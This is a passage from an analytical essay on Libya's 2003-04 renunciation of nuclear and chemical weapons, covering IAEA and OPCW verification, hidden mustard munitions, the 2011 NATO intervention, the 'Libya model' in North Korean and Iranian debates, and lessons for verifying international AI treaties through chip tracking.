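On 10 March 2004 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the member states that oversee the agency, found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement. Under the agency's statute, the Board reports such findings to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Annan (2004), in *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General*, passed on the Board's resolution, which reported the breach "for information purposes only" and praised Libya for putting it right. The Security Council responded in April with a statement welcoming Libya's decision.

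This was a sensible way to treat a confession. The Board recorded the violation rather than excusing it, but Libya faced no further penalty for admitting it. A harsher response would have given Gaddafi a reason to stop answering questions while most were still open.

### "Consistent" and "not inconsistent"

The IAEA gave its overall verdict in September 2008. It called a Libyan statement "consistent" if the statement was coherent and agreed with everything the agency knew, and "not inconsistent" if the agency had too little information to confirm it but no credible information against it. The agency said it had less confidence in the statements it called "not inconsistent".

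| What Libya said | IAEA finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The enriched particles came from foreign equipment | Consistent | Samples from Pakistani components and from Libya |
| It never acquired the means to make UF6 | Consistent | The equipment itself, and information from its manufacturers |
| Its own centrifuge work before 1992 failed and used no uranium | Not inconsistent | Old parts, swabs and interviews, but few documents |
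| It received only about 2 of the 20 tonnes of UF6 it had discussed | Not inconsistent | Interviews with Libyans and members of the network |
| It did nothing with the warhead drawings | Not inconsistent | Site visits, interviews and a review of Libyan industry |

The agency's verdict on the nuclear programme as a whole was "not inconsistent". It could not fully reconstruct some parts of the programme, because the work had been secret and lasted two decades, and Libya said it had lost much of the paperwork in repeated reorganisations. The agency still did not know where the UF6 had come from. Its analysts had compared impurities in the gas with old records of similar material and found no match. They also could not trace the source of some laboratory samples of uranium, because the supplier had falsified the labels.

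Inspectors could count drums and seal centrifuges, but no amount of access would let them show that nobody had kept a copy of the warhead drawings. Libya said it had received only the papers it handed over and no electronic copies. The IAEA had written in 2004 that it was "practically impossible" to prove or disprove this. By 2008 the agency knew that members of the network had held a good deal of weapons information on computers, some of it more up to date than a related document found in Iran.

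Nearly five years after the announcement, the IAEA said that Libya had not diverted any of its declared nuclear material, and that the issues the agency had raised with the Board were no longer outstanding. Although the Libyan government was cooperating, the agency had not yet concluded that the country had no undeclared material or activities. It said that it would keep working towards that conclusion.

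The IAEA's history in Libya gave it reason to be careful. It admitted that before December 2003 it had no actionable information about a secret programme. ElBaradei told reporters that no inspection system could detect small, easily hidden items, though he hoped it would notice a country moving to industrial scale. Yet the plutonium work and some secret conversion experiments had taken place at Tajura, the site of Libya's declared reactor. In 1982 Libya had even asked the IAEA for help producing uranium fluorides, and three years later it got a small training project in fluoride chemistry.

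### The mustard agent

Libya had chemical weapons to give up, but no nuclear ones. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in February 2004, which brought in the treaty's verification body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Hart and Kile report in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* that Libya declared 23.62 tonnes of sulphur mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs, along with 3,563 empty aerial bombs and more than 3,000 tonnes of precursors, the chemicals used to make such agents. Other accounts put the mustard at about 25 tonnes.

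The bombs were quick to destroy. Workers laid them out in the desert and drove bulldozers over them. An American and British team filmed the first ones being crushed as proof. The OPCW then asked Libya to stop and wait for OPCW inspectors, who watched workers crush the rest by early March.

Libya kept its mustard agent in plastic jugs, in stores near Tripoli secured by little more than a padlock. Mahley persuaded the Libyans to move it to a bunker deep in the desert, where it stayed for years. Destroying it safely required an incinerator, and the United States agreed in 2006 to pay $45 million towards one. A company in Ohio had built it and was testing it when Libya pulled out of the contract in June 2007. The Libyans objected to the cost-sharing and liability terms, but they were also annoyed that relations with Washington were improving so slowly. The OPCW had already moved the deadline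 from 2007 to the end of 2010, and Libya missed that one too. It had destroyed only about half of the agent and precursors when the uprising against Gaddafi began in 2011. Tobey also blames the Americans and other governments, who had turned their attention to more urgent crises.

After Gaddafi's fall, the interim government found and reported several hundred undeclared munitions filled with mustard agent. The American and British teams and the OPCW had all missed them. The amount of agent was small next to the declared stockpile, but the munitions mattered because they were ready to use. Libya had declared only agent in jugs and empty bombs, which an army would have had to fill before using.

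Tobey concludes that Gaddafi cheated. It is hard to believe that nobody in the chemical programme remembered several hundred filled weapons, though Libya's records were poor enough that an honest oversight is conceivable. Tobey still thinks the disarmament made it harder for Gaddafi to use chemical weapons against the rebellion. That seems right, since several hundred munitions are a much smaller arsenal than 3,563 bombs and the agent to fill them.

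An international effort destroyed the last of the mustard, including the hidden munitions, by January 2014. In an account from that year, Tobey treats this as the end of the chemical arsenal, but hundreds of tonnes of precursors were still in the desert, in a country returning to civil war. In August 2016 a Danish ship took the last 500 tonnes or so from the port of Misrata to Germany, where a state-owned company finished destroying them in late 2017, almost fourteen years after the renunciation.

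Nobody found a biological weapons programme. According to the Arms Control Association, Libya admitted that it had once meant to acquire equipment for one, and it gave the visiting experts access to facilities that could have been used for one. Hart and Kile say that Britain and the United States reportedly still believed that Libya had built certain agricultural and pharmaceutical plants partly with biological weapons in mind.

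### Reactor fuel and yellowcake

Some nuclear material stayed in Libya after 2004. The reactor at Tajura ran on highly enriched uranium, and Reuters reported in February 2004 that Libya had agreed to convert it to low-enriched fuel. More than 15 kg of unused fuel went to Russia that year, and the used fuel was supposed to follow. In November 2009 Libya refused to let a Russian aircraft take away the last batch, which contained about 5 kg of highly enriched uranium, and the casks sat at Tajura for a month before Libya relented. Leaked American diplomatic cables attributed the delay to Libyan anger over how little the country had received for disarming.

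Libya's yellowcake stayed in the country. In March 2023 IAEA inspectors found that ten drums, holding about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium, had disappeared from a site outside the Libyan government's control. Forces in eastern Libya soon said they had found the drums near the border with Chad, and the IAEA later confirmed that most of the uranium had been found. The uranium was no use for a bomb without a conversion plant and centrifuges, so removing the equipment had been the right priority. But the IAEA still had to monitor the uranium in a country where it could not always send inspectors.

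### Why cooperation was not enough

Mahley compared his work in Libya with that of UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s, who had needed "bulldog tenacity" to get information out of Saddam Hussein's officials. In Libya, he wrote, "When we asked to go to a location, we were taken there." He attributed this to Gaddafi's decision, which had reached every level of the government, so junior officials knew they were supposed to help. When they were still afraid to open a building or hand over a document, Mahley took the matter to a small committee of Libyans close to Gaddafi.

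Libya's changing count of its empty bombs supports his explanation. In October 2003, while the talks were still secret, the Libyans told the visiting experts that they had 1,500. By the following spring they had declared 3,563 and had shown the teams a desert ranch full of bombs that Western intelligence had not known about. Asked why the first figure was so low, they said they had not believed Gaddafi would go through with disarmament. The public announcement that the Americans and British had insisted on seems to have convinced them.

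ElBaradei said in February 2004 that a country with a secret programme in its past owed inspectors "maximum transparency and maximum cooperation", and that Libya was so far a good example (UN News, *UN nuclear watchdog report chief hails Libyan cooperation*, 2004). But such cooperation mostly means answering requests, and inspectors can only ask about what they have reason to suspect. The early meetings with Khan and the plutonium designs came out because people outside Libya had been involved and were willing to talk. No outsider seems to have known about the filled munitions, which came to light only when the people who had hidden them lost power.

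## Whether disarmament paid: the "Libya model" after 2011 and its use in debates about AI

Most of Libya's nuclear equipment left the country within three months of the announcement, but the rewards took longer. The White House announced the first large easing of sanctions on 23 April 2004 and lifted most of the rest that September. (*They Will Laugh at Us* dates the easing to 23 April 2005, which looks like an error.) The United States restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism by the end of June. In October 2007 Libya won a seat on the UN Security Council.

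According to Pauly, Bush and Blair had discussed at Camp David how Libya's example might persuade other states to disarm. Under the original "Libya model", a state that fully and verifiably gave up its weapons programmes would get better relations in return. Rewarding Libya was awkward because the American sanctions over weapons, terrorism and human rights overlapped, and officials had to work out which ones they could lift for disarmament alone.

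Libya got much less on security. The United States never gave it a written guarantee, but Britain did, in a "Joint Letter on Peace and Security" of 26 June 2006. In it, each country promised to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against the other's territory or political independence.

By then, many Libyan officials regretted the deal. Braut-Hegghammer recalls in her Wilson Center essay that the officials she interviewed in 2005 and 2006 felt cheated and humiliated. The economic revival they had hoped for had not come, and they complained that international forums treated them as second-class participants. They also resented speculation that Libya had disarmed for fear of sharing Saddam's fate. Castelli adds in a Stimson Center essay that Libya had expected weapons sales and help with civilian nuclear power. Some of this was impatience, since Libya was still on the terrorism list for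 most of that period. But the anger outlasted the listing, as the 2009 quarrel over the reactor fuel showed.

### The bargain in 2011

Protests broke out in Benghazi in February 2011 and became an armed revolt. By mid-March Gaddafi's forces were close to retaking the city. The Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians on 17 March, and American, British and French forces began attacking two days later. NATO then took command. On 20 October rebels captured and killed Gaddafi near Sirte, after NATO aircraft hit his convoy.

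Pauly searched the memoirs of Barack Obama and five of his officials for signs that the 2003 bargain had affected the decision to intervene, and he calls the bargain a "nonfactor". At a crucial meeting, Obama asked his senior advisers for their views. Robert Gates and Joe Biden were among those who opposed intervening, and Hillary Clinton and Susan Rice were among those who supported it. None of them seems to have mentioned the bargain or nuclear proliferation. The subject came up only when Obama turned to the junior staff. A few worried that an attack might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, and the discussion moved on.

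Memoirs are weak evidence that nobody raised a subject, especially when their authors would rather remember a debate about preventing a massacre. But the *New York Times* interviewed more than half a dozen participants, and their accounts agreed with the memoirs.

Pauly concludes that Britain and the United States both went back on their word. The case against Britain looks stronger because it had signed a letter, though the letter echoed the UN Charter, which permits force authorised by the Security Council. That gave Britain a defence for protecting Benghazi, but a poor one for helping to overthrow the government, given the letter's promise about political independence. The United States broke no written promise, but its negotiators had told the Libyans that they were not seeking regime change, and Gaddafi had disarmed partly on that understanding. William Burns, one of those negotiators,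 later credited him with keeping his side of the deal on terrorism and nuclear weapons. Gaddafi had hidden chemical munitions, but the US government did not know this in 2011, so his cheating cannot have been a reason for the intervention.

### The lesson in Pyongyang and Tehran

Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea described Libya's disarmament as "an invasion tactic to disarm the country." Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West in return for incentives that Khamenei compared to sweets for a child. The Stimson Center essay also quotes Saif al-Islam, who told Russian television that the war was "a good lesson for anybody" about trusting NATO.

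North Korea had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so Libya's fate in 2011 can't explain why it built them, but it gave Pyongyang a good argument for keeping them. The state news agency made that argument in 2016, citing both Saddam and Gaddafi. In June 2026 Kim Jong Un said that acting as a nuclear state was the only way to cope with an unpredictable world, according to AsiaOne's *Kim says North Korea will exercise its position as nuclear state* (2026).

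By 2018 the phrase "Libya model" could refer to either Libya's disarmament or Muammar Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011. That April John Bolton, Donald Trump's national security adviser, said on television that he had the Libya model of 2003 and 2004 in mind for North Korea, meaning early and complete surrender of its weapons programme. North Korean officials took this as a reference to the overthrow, rejected the comparison and threatened to call off Kim Jong Un's planned summit with Trump. Trump then said that he was not following the Libya model, but he described it as "total decimation" and suggested that it would probably happen if Kim refused a deal. Trump and Kim met in Singapore that June, but North Korea kept its weapons.

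Benjamin Netanyahu revived the earlier meaning of the "Libya model" in April 2025, before talks between the United States and Iran. L'Orient Today's *Is the Libyan model applicable to Iran* (2025) quotes him as saying it would be good to disarm Iran diplomatically "as it was done in Libya". Eichner's *Netanyahu outlines Israel’s demands for Iran nuclear deal ahead of US-Iran talks* reports that the next day he said he wanted outsiders to "go in, blow up the installations" and dismantle the equipment under American supervision. Libya's disarmament did not involve blowing up nuclear installations, and the country kept its research reactor.

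Iran was never likely to accept the Libya model. The Arms Control Association's *The Art of a New Iranian Nuclear Deal in 2025* argued that Tehran would insist on being able to restore its leverage quickly if Washington broke its word, just as Washington could quickly restore its pressure. Gaddafi had kept no such option, because his centrifuges had been shipped to Tennessee.

Khamenei refused to give up Iran's nuclear programme as Gaddafi had given up Libya's, and he also died in a war with the United States. In June 2025 Israel fought a twelve-day war with Iran, and the United States bombed several Iranian nuclear sites. DW reported that Netanyahu still demanded afterwards that Iran dismantle its enrichment equipment. On 28 February 2026 a US-Israeli strike on Khamenei's compound in Tehran killed him and set off a regional war.

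Iranian politicians now argue openly about the country's nuclear doctrine, under which Iran stays in the NPT and does not build a bomb. An early sign of the change came in October 2025, when the former defence minister Ali Shamkhani said that if he could go back to the 1990s, he would support building a bomb, according to *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* by INSS, an Israeli research institute. By November 2026 members of parliament were debating whether to leave the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that month that Russia and China opposed a change of doctrine. Naharnet's *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine* (2026) adds that Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, has not overturned his father's religious ruling against nuclear weapons.

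Araghchi went further in Doha on 5 December. *Ahora es una pregunta legítima* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports him as saying that neither the NPT nor the 2015 nuclear deal had protected Iran's facilities. He said that withdrawing from the NPT was now a legitimate question, though he was not proposing it and hoped that a negotiated settlement would let Iran stay in. Ghanem (2026), in *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine*, read the speech as a hint of change, but it may equally have been a bargaining position. The doctrine has not officially changed, but outsiders would have trouble telling if it had, because Iran has barred IAEA inspectors from its nuclear sites.

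### Gains against risk

Gaddafi's death doesn't prove that he chose badly in 2003, since a reasonable bet can still lose. For a ruler, disarming pays if

G > (D − K) × C

where G is what he gains from sanctions relief and better relations, D is his chance of overthrow if he disarms, K is his chance of overthrow if he keeps the programme, and C is what overthrow would cost him. A ruler who may be killed will put C very high. If he values survival at fifty times the gains, disarming pays only if it raises his risk by less than two percentage points.

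People who think Libya made a mistake believe that D was much larger than K. They can point out that the revolt was losing when NATO started bombing. A domestic uprising began Gaddafi's fall, but he might well have survived it without NATO's aircraft, and NATO would have hesitated to bomb a country with nuclear weapons. According to Press TV's *Nuclear deterrence* (2026), an opinion article from Iranian state media, Trump made much the same point about Iran in September 2026, when he said that if it had the bomb he would be "calling the leader politely."

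Libya had no bomb to give up. Keeping the programme would have saved Gaddafi only if Libya had finished a weapon by 2011, a revolt had broken out anyway, and the weapon had deterred NATO from intervening. Suppose the chance of finishing was one in ten, the chance of a revolt was one in five, and the weapon was certain to deter NATO and save him. Disarming then added 0.1 × 0.2, or two percentage points, to his risk of overthrow. These figures are guesses, but a one-in-ten chance of finishing is, if anything, too high for a programme as weak as Libya's.

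K also includes the risk that the programme would provoke an attack. The CIA had people inside Khan's network, and Libya could not have hidden a plant of 10,000 centrifuges from the agency for long. If the chance of an attack that toppled Gaddafi was more than two per cent over those eight years, disarming made him safer on these numbers.

Iraq and Iran give little reason to think that an unfinished programme would have deterred an attack on Libya by leaving other governments unsure what it had. Suspicion about Saddam's weapons helped bring about the invasion of Iraq. Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further, and was still attacked in June 2025. Libya itself still had about half of its mustard agent in 2011, and NATO intervened anyway.

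Disarmament probably didn't cause Gaddafi's fall, and it brought him several years of better relations. That is little comfort to a government deciding whether to disarm now. North Korea already has the weapons, so its chance of finishing them is 100 percent rather than one in ten, and giving them up would add far more to its risk. Iran's case is less clear. Press TV argues that Iran stopped short of a bomb and was attacked anyway, which makes a bomb look like the rational choice. But the same facts could also show that being close to a bomb is dangerous, and Iran would have to stay close for longer to finish one. Press TV's complaint that the strikes came during negotiations is still serious. If negotiating doesn't make a state safer, K matters less to its decision, because D looks high as well.

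### Libya and agreements to restrain AI

Libya has hardly figured in proposals for AI treaties, which draw more on the NPT and on arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has managed, provided governments prepare. Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which gives inspectors something physical to look for. Baker argues that governments would need ways to inspect this hardware without exposing secrets, and an early inspection system, even one with gaps, that they could extend quickly.

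Two later proposals are more detailed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, ranging from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, though engineers have yet to build or test much of the technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the computing power used in training and track chips. The comparisons with Libya below are based on the Libyan record, not on these papers.

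An AI agreement would probably start with a declaration, as Libya's disarmament did. Inspectors could check a declared stock of chips against the producers' records, as they did with Libya's yellowcake. Finding out what the chips had been used for would be harder. Stray particles revealed the history of Libya's second-hand centrifuges, but chips keep no comparable residue of the models they have trained. Inspectors would need logs and witnesses, and both were hard to obtain in Libya. That is a good reason to start monitoring before an agreement depends on it, as Baker recommends.

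AI chip suppliers should be easier to trace than Khan's suppliers, who were scattered across the world. A few companies design the most advanced AI chips, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes most of them. But a smuggled chip could be used sooner than Libya's centrifuge parts, which were useless without the missing rotors, since it needs only a server and electricity. A government can also rent computing power abroad, so counting the chips on its territory would understate the computing power it can use.

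The comparison is least encouraging for files. The IAEA could not rule out that someone had kept an electronic copy of the warhead drawings, but without enriched uranium a copy was of little use to Libya, so removing the centrifuges solved most of the problem. A trained AI model is a file, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Inspectors could watch an official delete one copy and still not know whether another existed. Old models normally lose value as newer ones appear, but under an agreement that stopped development, a hidden copy would remain nearly as capable as the best models. A treaty could therefore limit new training with some confidence, but it could not guarantee that every copy of a dangerous model had been deleted.

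Whoever stopped first would also need some assurance. The United States or China would mainly fear that the other would carry on and overtake it, rather than invade. They could reduce that risk by stopping together, in stages. Libya could not do this because the Americans and British were not offering to give up any programme of their own. The United States and China could also leave their chips in place under monitoring, so that either could resume if the other cheated. This resembles the guarantee that Iran was expected to want and has the same drawback, since a party that can restart quickly can also break the agreement quickly.

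A smaller country asked to give up its chips in return for access to other countries' AI would be closer to Gaddafi's position. It would hand over the hardware at once, then depend for years on a promise from governments that might change. In 2011 Obama's advisers set aside the bargain with Libya while arguing about something else, and most of them do not seem to have noticed. A treaty that required a formal vote before anyone could cut off the promised access would at least force the next government to discuss the decision.
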